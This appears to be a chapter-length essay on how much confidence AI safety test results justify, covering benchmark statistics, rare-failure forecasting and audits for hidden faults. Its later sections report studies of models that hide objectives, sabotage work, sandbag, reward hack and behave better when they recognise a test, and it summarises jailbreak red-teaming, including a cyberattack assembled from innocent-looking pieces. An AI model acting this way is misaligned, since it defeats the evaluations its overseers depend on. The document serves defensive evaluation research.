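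A judge's errors can also distort a comparison between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each answer harmfully half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes with each system, it labels 46% of one system's answers harmful and 60% of the other's. Another problem is that some supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. One benchmark's "adult content" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the same benchmark's ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that there was only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

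Harmless prompts usually raise the measured success rate, but they also make a clean result weaker evidence of safety. If no answer to a prompt could be dangerous, the prompt cannot expose an unsafe model, so an assessor should leave it out of *n*. Kaur accepts such criticisms but disagrees with people who conclude from them that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The table of 520 prompts supports Kaur, at least for harms that an unsafe model would cause about once in 100 prompts.

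### How strong the evidence has to be

Nobody can say whether a likelihood ratio of 0.10 is good enough without considering what a mistake would cost. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cost *L* times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing then has the lower expected cost only if the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to *L*. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio must then be no higher than

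1 / (*L* × prior odds).

Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a system is unsafe and thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as a delay. To approve the release, the regulator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Under the "half the rate" comparison, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, about 9,200 if it is 1 in 1,000 and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

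By the same rule, Anna should not release the model on this evidence alone. Her prior odds were 1 to 4, so with losses of 100 to 1 she needs a likelihood ratio of at most 0.04, and her test gives 0.10. A test that found 96% of faults would be just good enough.

The rule requires people to state openly what losses they are counting, which is useful because they may disagree. A developer loses money from a delay, while strangers may suffer much of the harm from an unsafe release, so a developer left to choose *L* may choose a low value.

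But treating the release of an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as the delay of a safe one fits badly with the "half the rate" comparison. If harm is proportional to the failure rate, the unsafe model does only twice as much harm as the safe one. Releasing it could then be 100 times as bad as a delay only if the safe model were barely worth releasing. A ratio that high makes more sense if "unsafe" means a failure rate many times higher than "safe", or a fault that a safe model does not have.

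### Similar prompts

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes a test for help with covert influence campaigns, which has 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. If the correlation were 0.1, the 160 conversations would be worth about 84 independent ones, and the upper bound from a clean result would rise from 1.9% to about 3.5%. If all ten conversations in a scenario always went the same way, there would really be only 16 trials, and the bound would be 17%. Kaur cautions that the effective sample size is an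 approximation, and recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is strong.

A report can also mix up its units. Kaur cites a 2023 model card in which Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was bad, then between four and 20 responses were bad, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, since they receive individual responses, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

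### Prompts unlike real use

In principle, a model could refuse every prompt on a benchmark and still fail on nearly everything its users ask. Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real questions, so good results on both do not mean the tests covered what users ask.

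This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem, because their prompts are meant to resemble attacks and most people who talk to a chatbot are not attacking it. It is more important to compare the prompts with what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such writing and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks. Developers hold records of real attacks privately, and OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests from both real use and human red teams.

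A model may also have learned to refuse a particular wording without becoming safer. Kaur points to attacks that succeed by rephrasing a request in the past tense, translating it or encoding it. Laboratories could test for this by rewording their prompts and by holding back whole families of attack until the end. Finding no failures on the held-back attacks would be much better evidence about attacks nobody has invented yet.

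### What developers report

Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers published about their models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4, and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. More recent reports are better in places. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, plus or minus 0.73 points, when testers used the model without extra instructions. With the standard instructions on Anthropic's website, the figure was 99.53%. The table includes margins of error but not the number of prompts.

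These results include failures, though not all of them are serious. Anthropic says it deliberately grades strictly. In one case, graders flagged an answer in which the model refused to name a drug dose but explained how to inject more safely. The perfect scores are harder to interpret. In long conversations about child safety on Anthropic's website, the model scored 100%, with no margin of error. If there were 100 independent conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

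The results from outside red teams include more useful numbers. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that tried to get information from the model on 100 harmful questions and 100 that had both harmful and legitimate uses. It succeeded on none of the harmful questions and two of the others. If the harmful questions were independent trials, the upper bound on its success rate for them is about 3%. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and could not produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. If those were independent trials, the bound would be about 1 in 2,200. If they made up 20 campaigns, the bound on a campaign's chance of success would be 14%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of campaigns.

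Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker show how a developer could report red-teaming campaigns. In each attempt at a task, such as encrypting a victim's files, the attacker can call the model up to 400 times, and it can go back and try another approach when the safeguards block it. Anthropic ran the test eight times for each model. If each attempt counts as one trial, an attacker that failed at a task all eight times could still have up to a 31% chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

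Whether red teaming has found nothing can be a matter of judgement. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to reproduce known cyberattacks. They never got a complete attack from the model alone, but they reported 11 possible breaches. In four of these, they asked for innocent-looking pieces and obtained a working attack with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic points out that its policy allowed the individual requests, and expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Testers could check this by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone. If it failed, Claude Fable 5.1 would have made a real difference to the attack.

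Anthropic concluded overall that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", and used almost the same words three weeks later for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was careful not to claim that no such jailbreak exists. How reassuring this conclusion is depends on how often the same testers find a critical jailbreak in a model that has one.

OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra rely more on comparisons. OpenAI found that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. About one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, which are only one layer of its safeguards. OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with the older model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

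The coding result is a real case of the "half the rate" comparison, and it needed a large sample. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and that AdvBench's 520 prompts would give them only a 23% chance. But a larger sample does not correct a judge's bias. If the monitoring program detected a smaller share of the new model's misbehaviour than of the old one's, the number of warnings could halve even if both models misbehaved equally often.

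## Estimating rare failures from small samples

An ordinary test with a few thousand trials can reveal little about a failure that happens once in a million uses. Red teaming may find such a failure sooner, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that it does so by favouring prompts that cause trouble, so its results don't show how probable the failure is in a given population of prompts. Researchers can learn more from a small sample by extrapolating from near misses, by making failures more common in the test and correcting for the change, or by using the failures they have found to estimate what they have missed.

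### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it. A pass-or-fail test treats all refusals alike, even if one request had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, then extend the pattern among the riskiest requests to requests too rare to appear in the test.

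Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest has a 1 in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third as queries become ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the forecast is:

| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer on each try | Source |
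|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Among 100,000 queries, the developer should therefore expect one that gets a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues do this by giving a query with probability *p* the score *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

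ln(share of queries scoring above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so support for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

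Their main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. For four models of the Claude 3 generation, the researchers calculated the probability that each query would produce one particular harmful sentence. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability in much larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were.

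The forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too high is safer than one that is too low, but a developer still couldn't treat these forecasts as a ceiling. Most were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

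The combined risk across all queries matters as well as the risk from the worst query. If 10,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person gets a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and found that it can be high even when no single query is very risky.

A fixed sentence is a convenient target because researchers can calculate its probability without generating any answers, but a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a key term. In cases where no test query had reached a 50% chance of producing the term but a later query did, the forecasts correctly predicted this three-quarters of the time.

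*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line has to stay straight as far as the forecast extends, and the test has to include the kinds of query that will turn out to be the worst. A developer can partly check for straightness by using a small part of a test to forecast the rest, but she can't check for kinds of query that the test lacks. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's refusals because of an odd feature that other prompts lack, ten billion uses would include about 100 such prompts, but a test of a million prompts would probably include none. The test's scores could then form a perfectly straight line without reflecting the danger.

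Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

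This seems to conflict with the earlier result that forecasts are more often too high. A likely explanation is that Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about each substance with one model and one set of instructions, so the queries resembled each other more than real prompts do. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis fits this explanation. Random error in fitting a line to a few points tends to push the forecast up, whereas leaving a kind of query out of the sample pushes it down.

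Their own remedy is to train the model until its worst cases become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare, dangerous kinds of prompt, so the result does not show that the remedy would work for kinds nobody has thought of.

### Making failures more common

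Measuring a very low probability directly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, an automated judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, the judge found at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

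Some of this rise may be due to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would have at least one answer flagged for 63% of the requests. The figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than that, though its error rate may differ between models.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, take samples from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer to correct for the change. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the altered model gives it once in ten. In 500 samples, the altered model will give it about 50 times. Each one counts as a thousandth of an answer, because the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give it. The estimate is 50 × 0.001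 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

In general, if *k* samples *x*₁, …, *xₖ* come from the altered model, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*).

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer.

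In the experiments, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, leaving out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harm. The check therefore cannot confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and some of their published estimates are below 1 in a billion.

The estimate can also be far too low or far too high if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original can cause. Suppose the original model in the example also gives a second harmful answer once in 1,000 tries, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000. A test with 500 samples would miss the second answer 99.5% of the time and put the total risk at about 1 in 10,000, when it is really 11 in 10,000. In the other 0.5% of tests, the second answer would get a weight of 100 and raise the estimate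 to about 20%. The average over many tests would be correct, but a developer may run only one. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by blending the altered model with the original, which keeps the two from differing too much.

Even an accurate estimate for one query may be a poor guide to the risk when the same request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. They confirmed the general effect with ordinary sampling. When they drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests from Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the original requests got at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the riskiest rewordings.

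Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues can also use accurate estimates for single queries instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because both groups contained rewordings of the same requests.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. Eshra and colleagues' method needs only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that come closest to causing a failure, generates variations that come at least as close, and repeats. If three rounds of keeping one prompt in ten lead to a set in which 20% of prompts cause the failure, the estimated probability that a random prompt causes it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in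 5,000.

Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, which were not typical of what users write. They therefore say that their figures are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often the failure happens in deployment.

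### Estimating what remains undiscovered

The two red teams described earlier each found 20 jailbreaks, one in a model that had 22 and the other in a model that had 2,000. They could tell the models apart by counting how often they found the same jailbreak again. If the teams chose their attacks at random, and every jailbreak was equally likely to turn up, the first team would keep finding the same ones, while the second would rarely find one twice.

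The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, approximates the chance that the next test will show a new kind of failure. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Suppose Anna examines 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds 12 failures of five kinds. One kind occurs six times, another three times, and the other three kinds once each. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure is therefore 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

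To see why, suppose she sets aside one of the 1,000 conversations at random. The chance that it shows a kind of failure absent from the other 999 is 3 in 1,000, because only three conversations contain a kind of failure that appeared once. If the next conversation comes from the same source, its chance of showing a new kind of failure is about the same.

The algebra gives the same answer. If each use has a probability *pᵢ* of showing failure *i*, then *n* tests will all miss that failure with probability (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. The expected chance that the next use will show something new is the sum over all kinds of failure,

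Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ.

The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ *npᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by *n* gives

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is slightly too high, but only by an amount that hardly matters when *n* is large.

Anna's overall failure rate is about 1.2%. Even if she repaired all five kinds of failure perfectly, about a quarter of the failures would probably remain, or about 3,000 a day at a million daily uses. If she had found no failures, the estimate would be zero, which is clearly too optimistic, so the rule of three would be better. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, suggests counting new kinds of behaviour as well as failures. The estimate is then an upper bound on the chance of a new failure, though probably a very loose one for a system as varied as a chatbot.

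The estimate is also imprecise in small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general bound on the error for independent samples. With 95% probability, the bound guarantees that the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 tests, and within about half a point for a million. The real error is usually smaller because the bound covers the worst case, but an estimate of 0.3% based on three one-off failures is still very uncertain.

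*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the estimate for deciding when to release software because it errs on the side of caution, but it does so only on average. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 tests averaged 29.3%, while the true chance of meeting a new bug averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the runs, so a developer relying on a single run would have had nearly an even chance of underestimating the risk.

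The estimate also depends on what counts as a "kind" of failure. If a model gives the same dangerous instructions in English and in French, an assessor could count one kind of failure seen twice or two kinds seen once each. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show the effect of such choices with 1,533 short recordings from movement sensors. They first sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 groups by also using the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The estimated share of situations with too little data rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

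Adaptive testing invalidates the estimate because the tests no longer come from the same source as the next use. If Anna's testers follow up her three one-off failures and reproduce each of them once, no one-off failures remain and the estimate drops to zero, even though the testers have learned nothing about other failures. Testers who avoid everything they have already found make the estimate too high, because nearly every failure they report is a one-off.

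Böhme examined a milder form of this problem with a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically and builds on those that produced something new. He ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and reports in *STADS* (2018) that the estimates still became more accurate as the number of tests grew. The estimates predicted what the fuzzer would find next, but Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a fuzzer may often trigger a bug that users rarely encounter, or the reverse, so only a sample of real use can show the risk to users. Bug databases can't replace that sample, because people often report a bug only once even if it affects many users. A repaired program also needs a new sample, since fixing a crash on the sign-in screen lets users reach previously unreachable faults.

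Rushby argued in 1992 against any extrapolation from software tests, because software can behave completely differently on two nearly identical inputs. Engineers can test a bridge at a few points, he wrote, because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Böhme replies that modern statistical methods do not assume smoothness. This seems right for the Good-Turing estimate, which works no matter how erratic the software is, as long as future inputs come from the same source as the tests.

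### Whether future use resembles the sample

Every method described here needs a sample that resembles future use, and OpenAI has tested how closely recent conversations resemble it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last response and had a new model write another. They used the new model's rate of bad responses to forecast its rate after release, then compared the two. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes.

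Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast, for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", was 1.7 in every 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the exercise with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

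This is encouraging evidence that ordinary users' prompts change slowly enough for a recent sample to be useful. Overall, though, the simulation's forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. The study left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models through its API, and conversations with attached files.

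The study also did not test forecasts of very rare failures. The researchers set a detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour, so a failure just below it could still occur about 30 times in every million responses. A developer could try to estimate rarer failures by applying Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to the simulated conversations, but the evidence for that method comes from models of the Claude 3 generation and from extrapolating to at most 1,000 times as many queries.

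Attackers are the hardest users to sample, because they change their methods in response to the model. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that one attack in a million will work. If somebody finds and publishes that attack, thousands of people may use it the next day, and the forecast would then be far too low even though the model has not changed.

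## Whether a test would catch a hidden fault

An assessor can weigh a clean result only if she knows how often the test catches faults that are present. Positive controls are the most direct way to measure this. Researchers plant faults in some models and count how many the testers find when they don't know which models have them.

### Finding nine faults out of ten

Suppose Anna's colleagues planted faults in ten models, and her test found nine. Her best estimate of the catch rate is 0.9, but ten models are a small sample. A test with a true catch rate of 0.61 would still find at least nine of the ten about 5% of the time:

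10 × 0.61⁹ × 0.39 + 0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The 95% lower bound on her catch rate is therefore only about 0.61, and the likelihood ratio of a clean result could be as weak as 0.39 instead of 0.10. The table shows how much the number of planted faults matters, assuming no false alarms and a 20% prior probability that the model is unsafe:

| Planted faults found | 95% lower bound on the catch rate | Weakest likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability that the model is unsafe after a clean result |
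|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 14% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 13% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 9% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 4% |
| 29 of 29 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.4% |

For Anna to be 95% confident that her test catches at least nine faults in ten, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 faults. This is the rule of three again, applied to missed faults instead of failures.

The lower bound is deliberately cautious. If Anna treated all catch rates as equally plausible before the trial, she would now expect a catch rate of 10/12, or 0.83. A clean result would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.17, and the probability that her model is unsafe would fall to 4%.

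She also has to try the test on models without the fault. If it raised no alarms on ten of these, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. With the worst-case rates of 39% for misses and 26% for false alarms, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.39/0.74, or 0.53.

### Teams searching for a hidden objective

An alignment audit is a search, by the developer or by outsiders, for hidden aims or harmful tendencies in a model. Marks and colleagues tested such audits in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective based on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

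The experiment showed that auditors can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but it gives weaker evidence of how often they would. Three of the four teams succeeded, which puts the 95% lower bound on the catch rate at only 25%. All four teams searched the same model, so the result can't show how the catch rate varies from one fault to another. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment with the same people, because those people now knew the answer.

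### Automated auditors

AI agents can play the same auditing game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found a model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

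A different agent searched more broadly and found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to read.

AuditBench is a larger collection of positive controls. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

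With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Success was easier here than in a real search for hidden faults, because the agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, could make ten guesses, and never had to declare a model clean.

More access to the model did not always help. In the easiest group to audit, tools for examining or altering a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47%. Against models with the stronger training not to confess, the same tools lowered it by about four percentage points. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have. By contrast, in the game that Marks and colleagues designed, Anthropic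 found that tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were crucial.

The catch rate also depends on the fault. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* found that effective methods for auditing language models needed some hint about where the harmful behaviour would appear, which a developer checking a new model may not have.

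A model can also underperform on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to pick out such models from a group of five. The team classified only one of the five correctly, or two after gaining more access.

### A control for a real audit

Anthropic cites its alignment audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the same audit on five models. They had trained three to sabotage Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and left two as harmless controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A researcher who normally works on these audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

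The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. This is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that does not hide what it is doing, but none of the saboteurs had learned to conceal its behaviour. Catching three out of three is also compatible with a catch rate of 37%.

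The agent's reports and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations involving the other two, but left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. If Anthropic had relied on the summaries, its catch rate would have been much lower, even with the same test conversations.

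### When suspicion replaces skill

Testers can catch more faults by becoming more suspicious of everything. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in research projects instead of models. An expert completed ten AI safety projects honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors with help from AI spent up to 90 minutes on each project they examined.

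Suppose an auditor "flags" a project when she thinks sabotage is at least 54% likely. By that standard, the auditors flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones, so passing the audit had a likelihood ratio of 0.49/0.69, or 0.71. With a threshold of 30%, they flagged 82% of the sabotaged projects but also 73% of the honest ones, so the likelihood ratio only improved to 0.67.

Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have done so. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 32% without running any experiments. Human auditors missed 16 of the 33 flaws entirely. These misses matter because developers increasingly use AI for safety research. If a model sabotaged that research, the developer's evidence about later models could be wrong.

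### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A test's catch rate on planted faults is useful only if real faults are about as easy to find, and they may well be harder. Researchers usually plant a fault with a short period of narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training leaves readable traces inside the model, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Researchers also can't plant kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

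But some planted faults may be harder to find than real ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental fault probably would not have had that training. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to behave badly doesn't have to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out a harmful plan for itself might reveal it in its reasoning.

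Neither argument is conclusive, but AuditBench suggests how large the difference could be. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how they were trained. If the success rate can more than halve when researchers plant the same fault in another way, an assessor should not expect it to stay the same for a fault that nobody planted. A cautious assessor would use the lowest catch rate among the kinds of control that might resemble the real fault. With a catch rate of 22%, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.78.

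Automated auditors have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's broad-search agent found several odd behaviours in the Claude 4 models, including one the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. This shows that the method works on some natural behaviours, but it doesn't give a catch rate because nobody knows what the agent missed. A developer could learn a little more by running a new test on old models whose faults were discovered only after release, though this would still leave out faults that nobody has found.

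### Models that recognise tests

A planted fault may also be easier to catch because the model does not realise it is being tested. Researchers measure a model's ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, by showing it records of tests and of real use and asking which is which. The usual score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%.

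In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 83% across nine leading models, and up to 95% for tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tested 12 models on newer material and found scores of 76% to 89%. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families they studied. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones, with scores above 70%.

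These studies measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, or whether its internal activity differs during one. They do not show that a model would consider whether it was being tested without being prompted, or that it would behave differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but saying so had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

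Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which models faced a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

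A change of that size could badly distort a test. To have a 95% chance of seeing the shortcut at least once, a tester needs eight runs if the model takes it 34% of the time, but 42 if it takes it 7% of the time. If the model recognised every test and never took the shortcut when it did, no number of runwould reveal the shortcut, and a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences. A developer therefore needs to know how often a model recognises a test and how that changes its behaviour.

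### What developers report

Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, treat models' ability to recognize tests as a problem. The Claude Opus 4.8 card mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". The Claude Mythos 5 card, from June 2026, calls the rates of such awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". The Claude Sonnet 5 card reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

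A fall in remarks about being tested would not be reassuring by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure of these remarks, but further analysis suggested that it could often recognise a test without mentioning it. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise more tests and say so less often.

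Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, recognised a test without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined the audit conversations. In 43% of them, it linked signs that the model recognised a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little information about how, or how much, those choices changed. This is a serious gap because the choices could be mostly trivial or could include cases where the model hid a fault.

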